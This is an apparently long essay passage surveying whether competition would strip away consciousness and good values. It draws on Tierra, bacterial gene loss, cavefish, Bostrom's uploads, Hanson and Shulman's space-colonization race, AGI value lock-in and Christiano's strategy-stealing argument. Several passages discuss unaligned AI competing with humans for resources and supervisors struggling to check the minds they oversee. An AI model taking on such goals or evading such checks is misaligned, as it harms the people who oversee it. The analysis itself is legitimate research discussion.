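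A single error could produce a parasite in Tierra. The error made the marker on a program's copying routine match the marker for the end of the program. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced a daughter without the copying routine, 44% shorter than the original. The daughter could not reproduce alone, but Tierra allowed programs to run one another's code, so it used a neighbour's routine. Ray (1996), in *parasites*, reports that such programs could replicate almost twice as fast as their hosts because they had only about half as much to copy.

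Tierra made outsourcing unusually easy. Every program used the same 32 instructions and found code by matching short patterns, so one program could use another's routine. Bostrom's uploads would first have to develop such a common standard. The hosts in Tierra also had no way to require anything in return for the use of their routines.

Dependence made the parasites vulnerable too. Ray found programs he called hyper-parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the hyper-parasite kept control of the parasite's processor and used it to copy itself. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. An upload that hired an executive module would run a similar risk, because the module might serve its maker's goals, and an upload that had given up its own judgement might not notice. This is a good reason for uploads to keep making their own decisions even after outsourcing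 arithmetic.

Whether selection in Tierra favoured smaller programs depended on how Ray allotted processor time. When every program received the same amount, self-sufficient programs shrank from 80 instructions to as few as 22. In runs where programs received time in proportion to their length, most stayed at 80 to 90 instructions for a long period, then grew abruptly to between 400 and 800. Whether uploads shed abilities may likewise depend on how they pay for hardware, since an upload that pays for every part it runs has a reason to drop the parts it seldom uses.

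In bacteria, selection can favour losing a gene even when the loss only slightly reduces what a cell needs. *Prochlorococcus*, the most abundant photosynthetic genus in the ocean, has no gene for an important enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide. Sunlight can produce enough peroxide in sterile seawater to kill *Prochlorococcus* within hours, but in the ocean it survives because other microbes remove the peroxide to protect themselves. Morris, Lenski and Zinser (2012), in *The Black Queen Hypothesis*, estimate that going without the gene reduces the iron each cell needs by about 0.2%. If growth increased in proportion, the descendants of a single mutant among 10²⁵ cells could make up 99% of the population in less than 125 years.

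The name of the hypothesis comes from the card game Hearts, in which players try to avoid the queen of spades but somebody has to hold it. Losing a gene pays as long as the relative saving, *B*, exceeds the cost, *C*. For a cell that cannot survive without protection, the cost is

*C* = (*k*ₘ − *k*)/*k*ₘ,

where *k* is the protection it receives and *k*ₘ is the amount it needs to grow at full speed. With a saving of 0.2%, cells keep losing the gene until protection falls 0.2% short of that amount. After that, further loss does more harm than good, so some cells keep the gene.

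If consciousness did something that other minds needed and could buy, it would probably survive somewhere, but perhaps only in a few suppliers serving a mostly unconscious economy. Similarly, less than 1% of the ocean's cyanobacteria can turn nitrogen gas into usable nutrients, although many communities depend on such nutrients. Gene loss also need not lead only to simpler organisms. *The Constructive Black Queen hypothesis* (Takeuchi, Fullmer and colleagues, 2024) argues that new functions can evolve under conditions that favour gene loss.

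Outsourcing also requires a reliable supply. In *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities*, Ramesh, Fara and colleagues (2026) grew normal *E. coli* alongside mutants that could not make one amino acid. When the mutants depended on what their neighbours leaked, they grew at 0.23 per hour, compared with 0.70 for the normal cells. When the researchers supplied the amino acid, the mutants grew slightly faster than the normal cells, at 0.90 compared with 0.84. If the supply were switched on and off and the cells adjusted instantly, the mutants would need it about 89% of the time to match the normal cells' average growth rate.

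Mutants grew 7–12% less for each 10% rise in the share of mutants nearby, because they were all drawing on the same leakage. Uploads might avoid this problem by paying suppliers, who would then have a reason to produce more when demand rose. But an upload that saved a few per cent by giving up an ability could still lose far more in a shortage.

Bacteria living inside insects show how dependent an organism can become. *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses* (Michalik, Franco and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest known bacterial genomes apart from those of organelles such as mitochondria. They contain about 50,000 and 52,000 base pairs, roughly a tenth of the smallest genome scientists have designed for a bacterium that can grow by itself. One has only 62 protein-coding genes with known functions. The two bacteria evolved independently from an ancestor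 that had a genome about three times as large and could help make seven amino acids for its host. Each can now make only one of them, phenylalanine.

Morris and colleagues attribute gene loss in symbionts like the planthopper bacteria mainly to chance. Only a few bacteria pass from one insect to the next, so even harmful losses can spread. The planthopper bacteria show that a lineage can lose almost everything except the service it provides, but they are poor evidence that competition would cause such losses or reduce a mind to a module in the same way.

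Cavefish are a closer comparison, because they have lost a sense, and brain tissue uses a lot of energy. Some populations of the Mexican tetra have lived in dark caves for so long that they have no eyes. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015), in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, calculated that vision takes 15% of resting metabolism in a sighted relative weighing 1 gram and 5% in one weighing 8.5 grams. The cavefish have also stopped raising their metabolism during the day. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014), in *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism*, estimated the energy saving from this at 27%.

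These savings are much larger than the 0.2% that may have been enough for *Prochlorococcus*, but they may not explain why the eyes disappeared. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, a 2023 review, notes that an experienced observer of these fish in their caves doubted they were short of food, though conditions may have been different when they first moved in. Another blind cavefish still senses its surroundings by generating an electric field, which can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* takes this as a sign that food is plentiful, and suggests that the fish probably lost their eyes because mutations that damaged the eyes no longer did any harm.

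A capacity that uses a lot of resources can therefore last if it is useful, and a useless one can disappear even if it uses almost none. Uploads would be less likely to lose useless capacities, because copying them would introduce almost no random errors. Consciousness would disappear from them only if somebody edited it out, replaced the parts that produced it, or removed it by accident while changing something else.

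### Might whole minds be cheaper?

Bostrom considers one reason why minds might stay in human-sized bundles, which is that their modules might all have to fit one another. For example, an arithmetic module might have to fit the language module it worked with, and both might have to fit the executive module. A common standard for modules might then be almost unworkable.

Economists have studied a similar problem in business. Bostrom cites Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist when people could buy every task on the market. Coase answered that using a market has costs, such as finding a supplier and agreeing terms. A firm grows until organizing one more task internally costs as much as buying it.

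The same comparison could determine which abilities an upload keeps. Suppose an upload needs 5 units of resources to do a calculation itself, but only 3 to outsource it: 1 to buy the answer and 2 to translate the request and check the result. It would do better to outsource. If the task is to decide whether to trust an old friend, a specialist might again charge only 1 unit, but explaining the history of the friendship might take 10, so the upload would do better to decide for itself. On this reasoning, outsourcing would begin with tasks that are easy to specify and check, and might stop before it reached judgements that draw on everything a mind knows.

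Better technology could also make it easier for uploads to delegate work to modules. In Bostrom's scenario, executive modules scan an upload's goals directly, so the upload doesn't have to explain them. Modules could be copied at will and connected in ways that biological brains don't allow. Bostrom suspects that human-type minds may be the best design only within the limits of human neurology.

The transaction-cost argument is good evidence against complete disassembly, because some knowledge will probably always be hard to transfer. It is much weaker evidence that the remaining bundles would be the size or shape of a human mind. Firms range from one person to more than a million, and their efficient size changes with the cost of communication.

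### Is consciousness a cost or a by-product?

The biological cases make it plausible that competition removes functions a mind no longer needs, but they don't show whether consciousness is one of those functions. In *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the fear that it is by comparing consciousness to a holiday. A demanding employer gives workers only as much holiday as it must, and in a sufficiently competitive world, employers might find workers who don't need consciousness at all.

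Carlsmith also considers the opposite possibility, that consciousness comes with any intelligent agent that can model itself and the world and reflect on its own thoughts. Even "locusts", his term for agents that care only about expansion, would need to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and solve new problems. If consciousness comes with that kind of intelligence, their world would contain a great deal of it. He regards the question as open.

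If consciousness depends on self-modelling, Bostrom's outsourcers might not be entirely mindless. An executive module that plans years ahead probably needs to represent itself, as an arithmetic module does not, because its plans depend on what it will later know and do. Consciousness might then survive in the modules that manage the others. There might be far fewer conscious minds than in a world of whole uploads, and they might have little in common with people.

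Functionalists define mental states by what causes them and what they cause. In their view, an accurate upload is as conscious as the person it came from, and a rival organized in exactly the same way would be conscious too. But a rival organized differently might get the same results without being conscious, as a calculator does when it adds up a bill. Functionalism therefore gives us reason to expect consciousness to survive competition only if the organization that produces it is also the most efficient way to do the work.

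Sceptics about machine consciousness would say that uploading itself removes consciousness, before selection among uploads begins. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running the right program is not enough to produce a mind, just as simulating a rainstorm does not make anyone wet. If he was right, uploads would be unconscious from the start, and Bostrom's distinction between the right and wrong kinds of machine would not help.

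Other sceptics think consciousness has no effects at all. If so, selection could not favour or oppose it directly, and it would last only as long as the physical process that produces it. William James objected in 1890 that if feelings did nothing, it would be a strange coincidence that burning hurts and eating when hungry is pleasant. His argument gives some reason to think that feelings have served a useful function in animals, but it doesn't rule out another process serving that function in a redesigned mind.

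Nobody has a reliable external test for whether a mind is conscious. An upload would say it was conscious, because the person it came from would have said so. A language module copied from a human might keep talking about its feelings after the rest of the mind had gone. If customers preferred workers who talked that way, competition could preserve the talk whether or not the experience survived. A civilization might therefore go through Bostrom's first scenario without noticing.

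### Could pleasure survive?

Carlsmith also asks whether selection could remove pleasure. Pleasure might be closely tied to agents getting what they want, in which case a competitive world full of agents with preferences would contain plenty of it. He finds this harder to believe than the equivalent claim about consciousness. He worries more generally that two things that usually occur together will stop doing so if competition strongly rewards only one of them.

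One reason to share his doubt is that choices depend only on how options compare. Suppose a mind chooses whatever feels best, and its possible experiences range from −10 (agony) to 0 (neutral). Adding 10 to every experience would make the range run from neutral to bliss, but the mind would still rank its options in the same order. An employer would get the same work from both minds. The philosopher David Pearce has long argued that people could be redesigned to feel only well-being, with differences in its degree guiding their choices. By the same reasoning, differences in degrees of suffering could guide a mind that never feels better than neutral.

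The overall level does affect one choice, whether to carry on. If stopping counts as 0, the first mind has no reason to continue and the second does. This fits Hanson's expectation that uploads who choose whether to copy themselves would be glad to be alive. But a mind might also carry on because it was too afraid to stop. Selection has already given most animals a strong drive to stay alive that persists even when their lives are miserable.

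## What would expansion into space select for?

Bostrom's scenarios depend on competition continuing for a long time with nobody able to stop it, and settling space could provide both conditions. Nothing known travels faster than light, so settlers at the edge of an expanding civilization could act centuries or millennia before anyone at home could respond. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, argued that selection would eventually fill this frontier with colonists who value little except staying at the front. Shulman (2012) disagreed, mostly about the physics, and argued that colonists who wanted to create good lives could expand almost exactly as fast if they were willing to delay creating them.

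### The race for empty stars

Hanson pictures space as a desert with scattered "oases", such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis, grows into a colony and launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights in unoccupied oases, so each one goes to whoever lands first. He assumes that colonists differ in their values and act independently, and that their technology has stopped improving.

The model has these main variables:

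- *s* is the time a colony spends at an oasis before launching seeds, including the time a seed needs to stop there.
- *x* is the distance a seed flies and *v* is its speed, so a generation takes *T* = *s* + *x*/*v*.
- *h* is a seed's hardness, meaning its ability to survive dust and cosmic rays.
- *R* is what a colony can spend on seeds, which grows with *s*. *C* is the cost of one seed, which depends on *v* and *h*.
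- *A* is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one, on average, to survive the flight.

Each colony therefore sends out *R*/*C* seeds, of which *G* = *R*/(*CA*) survive on average. The lineages at the frontier are those that maximize their average speed, *x*/*T*, while keeping *G* at 1 or more. A lineage with *G* below 1 dies out. If frontier colonists had a *G* above 1, some could grow slightly less in exchange for moving slightly faster, and would pull ahead. At a stable frontier, *G* is therefore exactly 1.

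Suppose that seeds fly at half the speed of light and that only one in ten survives each 10 light-years of travel. (The nearest star to the Sun is about four light-years away.) A colony could launch 10 seeds after 100 years, 1,000 after 150 years or 10,000 after 300 years. The table shows how far it could send each batch and still expect one seed to survive.

| Stay | Seeds launched | Distance | Flight time | Average speed of the lineage |
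|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 10 | 10 light-years | 20 years | 8.3% of light speed |
| 150 years | 1,000 | 30 light-years | 60 years | 14.3% |
| 300 years | 10,000 | 40 light-years | 80 years | 10.5% |

The colonists who leave after 150 years win, because leaving earlier means missing the period of fastest growth and staying longer gains them little. Hanson proves more generally that if the risk per light-year is constant, frontier colonists launch only once growth at their oasis has begun to slow.

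Because so many seeds die on the way, hardness is extremely valuable. If the colony in the example could halve the death rate per light-year, it would need only about 32 seeds to get one through instead of 1,000, so it could put up to 32 times the resources into each. Hanson equates a trillion ordinary seeds with a million that are twice as penetrating, or a thousand that are four times as penetrating.

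Colonists with other interests would fall behind. If a colony in the example spent half its resources on good lives, it could launch only 500 seeds and send them 27 light-years. Its lineage would advance at 13.2% of light speed, and after 100,000 years it would be about 1,050 light-years behind the front.

### What the colonists leave behind

Most of the colonized universe would eventually lie far behind the frontier, so Hanson also asks how colonists would behave there. Accidents and delays would push many lineages back, but if they kept their ancestors' values, they would still be trying to catch up. They would value a landing by how many daughter seeds it could get to unoccupied oases and how close those oases were to the frontier.

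Each generation would stay at its oasis longer than the one before and fall further back, but would also be more numerous. As the good oases filled up, seeds would try poorer kinds and put more resources into finding out which were unoccupied. If the seeds' hardness were fixed, each generation would send out more of them at a lower speed. Colonists who remained after a launch would want to leave as soon as they could, at least if the launch had slowed growth at their oasis.

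Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. The kindling is whatever lets a seed grow quickly into a colony. In a March 1999 message to the Extropian list, he wrote that if seeds grew faster in comets than in asteroids, for example, a system might end up with many asteroids and few comets. Starlight and the mass of stars might survive because they take too long to exploit. His title suggests that the race would destroy most of what space has to offer, but he never estimates the fraction, and his model allows for a very small one.

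Hanson also used the model to suggest that an alien wave might already have passed the Sun. The region would look empty because the colonists had rushed on, and a few oases like ours would have escaped. He proposed that astronomers could test this by looking for an advancing wall of colonization at some distance, an unexplained shortage of resources suited to fast growth, or debris from mines, launchers and failed seeds.

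### Borders and squatters

Hanson announced the paper to the Extropian list on 17 March 1998. Those who replied, under the title *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, questioned whether the race would be as destructive as he thought.

The programmer Wei Dai suggested that colonists could enforce property rights against their neighbours by treating violators' descendants as outcasts and attacking them. Hanson answered on 23 March that anyone who got ahead of the colonisation wave would be very hard to catch, because the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. People who stayed ahead might not care about being outcasts either. He also admitted that he preferred to leave property rights out because he could then predict behaviour from selection alone, without needing to know what the colonists wanted.

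Dai had also proposed that large regions might share a common ancestry, so that violations would occur only at the borders between them. Hanson thought each region would still have to expand at full speed for fear of its neighbours. On 26 March, Dai asked whether this pressure would apply only at the borders, so that regions would concentrate their resources there and perhaps leave their interiors almost untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long but said somebody would have to build a model to find out.

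Eugene Leitl asked why astronomers saw no artefacts. Hanson replied that the colonists might not stay long enough to build visible ones. On 28 March Leitl accepted this for the pioneers but thought mutation would produce squatters, who would settle down instead of moving on. He thought a single squatter could fill a galaxy within a few hundred thousand years, building structures as large as stars. Hanson found this plausible, though he hadn't modelled it and didn't know how much mutation to expect. A year later, Hal Finney suggested that a second wave could live on whatever the first had left. Hanson agreed and added that there might be a third and a fourth.

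Leitl's objection is more damaging than Hanson's brief reply suggests. Although selection at the front favours colonists who move on, selection in the regions they abandon favours those who stay and multiply. Most of the colonized volume would be behind the front, so those who stay might matter more to the future than the pioneers. Hanson notes that a second wave from the same origin would reach less than half the volume of the first if it moved at less than 79% of the first wave's speed, because volume scales with the cube of speed and 0.79 cubed is about 0.49. But even a much slower wave would eventually reach oases that the pioneers had abandoned.

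### Hanson's revision

Staying behind plays a much larger role in Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 book chapter about life a million years from now. He thought there was at least a 5% chance that its assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. Colonists at the front still devote almost everything to speed, but after a colony launches its seeds, a few members can stay behind, give up the race and develop their oasis.

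Hanson assumes that defending even a moderately developed oasis takes far fewer resources than invading it, so these settlers could hold what they had. They could also spread to deserted oases nearby. Providing for such settlers would take only a tiny fraction of a lineage's resources, so selection at the front would oppose it only weakly. In the example above, a colony that spent one-millionth of its resources on people who stayed would set its lineage back about half a light-day in 100,000 years.

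As a result, the regions behind the front would be full of life. What they were like would depend on which pioneers had left settlers behind and what those settlers wanted. Hanson considers these wants somewhat arbitrary, because selection at the front would hardly affect them. He also describes long "threads" of cooperating colonists stretching back from the frontier, who exclude outsiders and avoid sending two seeds to the same place. This is close to Dai's idea of regions with protected interiors.

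According to the chapter, people could still prevent the race while the economy near Earth was growing quickly, because richer and more advanced forces could overtake anyone who left without permission. Once growth slowed, a group travelling fast enough could never be caught. A single authority would therefore have to set the rules before large-scale expansion began.

### Shulman's reply

Shulman imagines two civilizations that begin expanding near each other at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. If the Locusts were certain to take nearly everything, the Eudaimonians' efforts would hardly matter. But if the two sides split the reachable universe evenly and wasted little, the outcome could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all.

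He expects a nearly even split, because the Eudaimonians could copy the Locusts until the last reachable galaxies were taken and only then start creating good lives. This argument is a special case of the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents with good values can copy any competitor's strategy and so have no built-in disadvantage.

The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry extra instructions, but any self-copying probe already needs an AI, maps of the sky and a huge technical library. Shulman guesses that the extra instructions might increase its data by one part in a billion. Since data would be a small part of the probe's mass, it might travel slower by only one part in a trillion. In the time the Locusts covered 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light-years behind and so arrive about four days later.

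Shulman argues that they wouldn't lose every galaxy over four days, because the races wouldn't otherwise be perfect ties. If the civilizations began 10 light-years apart, each would have a lead of up to ten years towards the galaxies on its own side. Dust, exploding stars and uneven distances between stopping places would also cause differences much larger than four days.

In an endless universe, the small disadvantage would eventually decide the outcome. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind. But space is expanding, and distant galaxies are receding too fast for anyone to reach them. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) puts the limit at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light-years, for a traveller moving at light speed. Colonists would run out of new territory long before selection could amplify a difference of one part in a trillion.

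Shulman accepts that the Eudaimonians would burn resources too. Early on, burning an extra star system for speed might win them many others. They would stop when they expected to gain less than they burned, and they would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they reached. The Locusts might dismantle whole star systems for a tiny chance of reaching the front.

### Patience, copying and defence

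Hanson conceded that this strategy could work for a group that controlled a large share of the initial frontier, but he thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. In Hanson's model, frontier colonists have unlimited patience for investments whose returns keep pace with the wave, but they discount whatever falls behind it, including the good lives the Eudaimonians would create there. The founders would therefore have to build in the patience this strategy needs, because selection would not supply it.

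They would also have to be patient before launch. Sandberg shows that if two groups know each other's plans, the richer one can send faster probes to all the same targets and take everything. A civilization that had spent half its wealth on good lives might lose to one that had saved. Over a billion light-years, starting a year earlier helps about as much as flying one part in a billion faster, which is a thousand times the handicap in Shulman's example.

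Like uploads, probes could copy themselves with almost no errors. A mutant that deleted the instructions about good lives would be only one part in a trillion faster, so selection would barely favour it. Mutants that settled too early would be a bigger problem, because they could occupy territory the Eudaimonians were saving for later. Colonies might also reinterpret their goals as they learned. Both dangers are smaller when colonies need to grow and launch new probes fewer times.

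Shulman's figure of one-trillionth for the burden of carrying the instructions is plausible for all but the smallest probes. Sandberg mentions payloads of 500 tons, 30 grams and less than a millionth of a gram. If memory needs 100 carbon atoms per bit, one-trillionth of a 30-gram payload could hold about 2 gigabytes. The same fraction of the smallest payload would hold only 50 bytes. But Shulman suggests that probes could carry just a directive to follow orders sent after them, and 50 bytes is enough for a cryptographic key identifying whose orders to obey. Passengers who wanted to live well on the journey would add far more mass than the instructions would.

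The Eudaimonians would then have to keep the territory they had claimed. Sandberg assumes that claimed territory is safe, partly because a civilization able to turn matter into energy could destroy its own resources rather than surrender them, leaving an invader with a loss. This threat would deter Locusts, who want resources for further expansion, but not an enemy that only wanted the Eudaimonians gone. Hanson also warns that long-distance weapons might destroy an oasis using few resources, even if nobody could capture it. Shulman concedes that the need for defence could disrupt plans lasting trillions of years, but he thinks settlers could still use their resources quickly.

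### How much speed costs

Hanson's selection effect requires many generations. If seeds advanced 30 light-years at a time, as in the example above, they would need more than 3,000 generations to cross a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide. In their 2013 paper *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg propose a different method. Using a small fraction of one solar system's resources, a civilization would send probes directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe would copy itself on arrival and send the copies to the stars around it. Expansion would then take two rounds of launches instead of thousands, so selection would have little time to act.

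Their scheme shows that such a project is feasible, but they did not optimize it for speed. A race might require much more energy, because the energy needed to accelerate a probe grows without limit as it approaches the speed of light. Accelerating a mass *m* takes (γ − 1)*mc*² of energy, where *c* is the speed of light and γ is the Lorentz factor, which is 1 at rest and rises with speed. The probe must also carry fuel to stop. The table applies Sandberg's formulas to each kilogram delivered, assuming perfect conversion of mass into energy and ignoring the expansion of space.

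| γ | Speed, as a share of light speed | Mass at launch | Mass converted into launch energy | Delay behind light over a billion light-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.6% | 3.7 kg | 3.7 kg | 155 million years |
| 3 | 94.3% | 5.8 kg | 12 kg | 61 million years |
| 10 | 99.5% | 20 kg | 180 kg | 5 million years |
| 100 | 99.995% | 200 kg | 20,000 kg | 50,000 years |

As a probe nears light speed, each further increase in speed takes far more energy than the last, yet still gets it there thousands or millions of years sooner. Whoever arrives first may take a whole galaxy, so competitors would have good reason to use the extra energy. The mass required would still be negligible beside a billion galaxies. Sending a million 30-gram payloads to each of them at γ = 10 would use less than a ten-millionth of the Moon's mass. If the probes braked with fusion rockets instead of ideal ones, each kilogram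 delivered would require about 80 billion kilograms at launch, and the whole programme would consume about four Earths.

Interstellar gas also sets a practical limit on speed, because even thin gas strikes a fast probe like a proton beam. Sandberg calculates that this would heat a one-metre cube to 1,800 kelvin, roughly the melting point of iron, at γ = 12, and a long thin cylinder to the same temperature at γ = 96. Once both sides reached such a limit, neither could go faster by spending more resources.

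Dust is harder to assess. By Sandberg's formula, a grain of 2.5 millionths of a gram could break every bond in a 30-gram probe travelling faster than about 13% of light speed. Typical interstellar grains are more than a million times lighter and would not destroy it. Nobody knows exactly how common the heavy grains are, and some results suggest there are more than astronomers expected. The number of probes needed for one to survive grows exponentially with distance, so the distance a probe can safely fly may have a fairly sharp limit. If that limit is only a few dozen light-years, expansion would again require the long succession of generations in Hanson's argument.

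Longer journeys might also require stops, because the expansion of space gradually slows a probe. A probe launched at half the speed of light could reach galaxies up to about 4 billion light-years away. If it stopped to accelerate again every billion years, it could reach galaxies 7.5 billion light-years away. Even with these stops, the journey would involve perhaps dozens of generations, compared with thousands for the short hops.

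### Which facts decide the dispute

Dai returned to the question in 2026, in an online exchange about whether competitors could gain a larger share of the universe by burning more resources. His critics argued that a small fraction of those resources would be enough to launch enormous numbers of probes at nearly the maximum speed. Dai answered that colonists could also send more ships, including warships, and might convert stars into energy quickly with small black holes.

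He offered a simple model in which two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each spends an amount *c* of the first galaxy, and the second is divided in proportion to spending. If the other player spends *c*′, a player ends up with

0.5 − *c* + *c*/(*c* + *c*′).

In equilibrium, each side uses 0.25, so together they use up half of the first galaxy and still divide the second equally. If they were competing for two galaxies instead of one, by the same equation they would use up everything they started with. But this result assumes that using more resources always wins more territory. If a modest fleet at top speed can secure a galaxy and nobody can take it away later, there is no reason to use more.

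One participant, who had previously thought Hanson was probably right, estimated about a 30% chance that an uncoordinated race would waste most of the galaxy's resources. He thought probes could reach every star in the galaxy in one or two hops, but was less sure about travel between galaxies. Nobody in the exchange had a worked-out model of fighting over new systems.

Shulman therefore has the better case about speed. The instructions can be tiny, the reachable universe is finite, and a fast launch takes little energy compared with what it gains. Hanson's frontier would become much more likely if dust or poor engines forced colonists to advance in short hops, or if the side with the most ships could keep taking territory from the others. The short hops look avoidable under present physics, but physics gives us little evidence about the warfare.

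If territory can be defended, expansion would mostly preserve the values of the groups that launched first and had the most resources. Competition before launch would then influence what fills the universe more than competition in space would.

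## Can agents keep their values while they compete?

Shulman's Eudaimonians would have to behave like Locusts for billions of years and still want something else when they stopped. Their values might change during that time, or might make them less competitive. Any agent that competes for the sake of something other than winning faces both dangers.

### Workers and the values they serve

Carlsmith uses the example of parents who hire a guard to watch over their sleeping children to show that labour, the values that direct it, and the people it benefits can be separate. The guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the values, and the children are what the parents value. Neither the parents nor the children need to be good at guarding. Today the same person usually fills all three roles, because most people work for their own benefit.

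Carlsmith thinks biological humans will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive at almost all work. He points out that hoping customers will always want human priests and poets assumes humans will still have the power to pay for them. Human values might survive competition better than human labour. Each person could have an AI that earned money for them and fought off threats, leaving them free to spend the money on things that didn't have to compete with anything. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and doubts that values separate so neatly from the people who hold them, but he accepts it for the sake of argument to see whether goodness would still be at a disadvantage.

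He distinguishes two problems that might put it there. The first is that an AI developer may have to work harder to make a system pursue what people want rather than something easier to measure, such as clicks. Researchers call this an alignment tax. The second comes from the content of the values. An AI that perfectly serves an owner who refuses to lie will also refuse to lie, and may lose business to an AI that is willing to. Better engineering could remove the first problem but not the second.

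### Keeping a value intact

Computers can already protect information from accidental change very well. Suppose a machine stores three copies of every bit and regularly corrects any copy that differs from the other two. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks, and the flips are independent, the chance that two flip before the next check is about three in a trillion. With five copies, the chance that most of them flip is about one in 10¹⁷. Error-correcting codes give similar protection with much less storage. By comparison, a human child has several dozen mutations that neither parent had.

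The calculation fails if one accident can damage every copy, so Bostrom suggests that uploads keep backups in widely separated places. For self-copying machines, he describes another safeguard, in which designers encrypt the control systems so that almost any random change would destroy the machine. Errors would then hardly ever produce a working mutant for selection to act on.

In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) apply this reasoning to whole civilizations. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, would make it possible to perfectly preserve detailed specifications of many different values, including a tyrant's. Institutions run by AGI could pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions, unless a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action interrupted them.

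A preserved specification still needs a mind to interpret it and act on it, and Finnveden and colleagues treat interpretation and loyalty as separate problems from storage. Both problems would be easier to solve if a mind stored its goals separately, where learning couldn't change them. Human brains don't seem to work like that, and in today's AI systems the same training adjusts both knowledge and preferences. An institution could stop one mind from learning and have it supervise others that continue to learn and work. But the supervisor would understand less and less of their work unless it relied on explanations from the minds it was meant to check.

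Bostrom expects uploads to change unpredictably as they learn and exchange modules, and these changes could affect their values too. An upload that loved music when it was copied might, as it matured, come to want only to multiply, even though nobody could have found that tendency in the original. To rule this out, a society might have to ban enhancement, personal experiments and any change in how it was organized. Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself.

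In the Price equation, these changes belong to the transmission term. Perfect copying would set only part of that term to zero, and selection among existing types would continue. Suppose fitness maximizers multiply 1% faster per generation than eudaimonic agents. If nobody changed type, the maximizers would grow from 1% of the population to half in about 460 generations, like type B earlier. Now suppose there are no maximizers at the start, but one eudaimonic agent in 10,000 turns into one each generation. Maximizers would still reach half the population in about 460 generations. If conversions were a hundred times rarer, it would take only about twice as long.

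Converting maximizers back into eudaimonic agents would help more. Bostrom notes that a eudaimonic population could last if the flow back into it were at least as large as the flow out. In the example, if some process converted 2% of the maximizers back each generation, they would level off at about 1% of the population. The conversion rate has to exceed the maximizers' growth advantage, and they would probably resist being converted. Trusted copies with the power to reverse changes might carry out some of these conversions, but an upload that wanted only to multiply from the start would have no reason to appoint any.

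### Copying a rival's strategy

Maximizers win in these examples because they multiply faster, but it isn't obvious that they would. The main argument that they needn't is the strategy-stealing assumption, which takes its name from game theory. In some board games, the second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use that strategy.

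Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines a world in which humans control 99% of resources and an unaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with theirs, controls 1%. Following an argument from the researcher Jessica Taylor, he divides the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and each using the AI's methods. All 100 competitors are then in the same position, so each can expect a hundredth of the future, and humans as a whole can expect 99%. The argument assumes that for any strategy the AI could use, a human group with similar resources has an equivalent one that gains as much "flexible" influence, meaning influence that people can acquire now and decide how to use later.

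Carlsmith illustrates this with a utilitarian, who wants to fill the universe with happiness, and a paperclip maximizer, which wants to fill it with paperclips. Both need energy, factories, allies and weapons, so the utilitarian, like Shulman's Eudaimonians, can behave exactly as its rival does until the competition is over. If they start with equal resources, neither has an advantage, because neither uses any of those resources to pursue its values while they compete.

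An AI working for people can copy the way an unaligned AI makes money by making the same investments and putting the profits in a different account. A strategy that relies on help from others is harder to copy, because an agent that works mainly with others who share its values does well only if there are enough of them. Christiano therefore thinks a majority can copy a minority's strategies, but not always the other way round.

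In comments on Christiano's essay, Dai doubted that people could use even a loyal AI in this way. An AI that defers to its owner's judgement would also act on the owner's mistakes, and the owner might not understand a subtle strategy well enough to approve it. Christiano replied that the owner's instruction would be closer to "make me money and keep me in control of it" than to "start a car company", and that the AI would interpret it according to what the owner would want after careful thought. Dai suspected that Christiano was assuming narrow instructions when he argued that the AI was safe, and broad ones when he argued that it was competitive.

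Dai has a point, because the broader the instruction, the more the owner has to trust the AI's view of where careful thought would lead. Christiano treats the assumption as an approximation that is good enough to act on, though not strictly true, while he looks for the places where it fails. He thinks the most important of these is the difficulty of building AI that does what people want.

### Where copying fails

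Carlsmith's hardest case is the locust, which might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Neither the utilitarian nor the paperclip maximizer would do this, because it would destroy the resources they want. Shulman's calculation suggests that such waste might not give locusts an advantage in expanding, but Carlsmith distrusts anyone who is confident about how wars in space would go. A commenter on his talk estimated that there is about an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage, and that leaving locusts alone would lose roughly 20% of the future's expected value.

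Some agents are at a disadvantage because there are things they refuse to do. A paperclip maximizer will lie, cheat and steal whenever that helps it make more paperclips, while an agent with firm moral constraints won't. The size of the disadvantage depends on how often cheats get away with it. Christiano thinks strong scruples about how to acquire resources would probably break the strategy-stealing assumption unless the majority agreed to crush anyone unscrupulous.

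Agents without fixed rules can have a similar problem. Suppose the most productive workforce is one that suffers constantly. A utilitarian has no rule against using such a workforce, but the suffering counts against the happiness the utilitarian hopes to create later. It can match the power of a rival who uses one only by accepting a worse result by its own standards. Many people infer from the success of liberal societies that tyranny and exploitation are inefficient, but Carlsmith replies that this evidence covers about a century and a small fraction of possible political systems.

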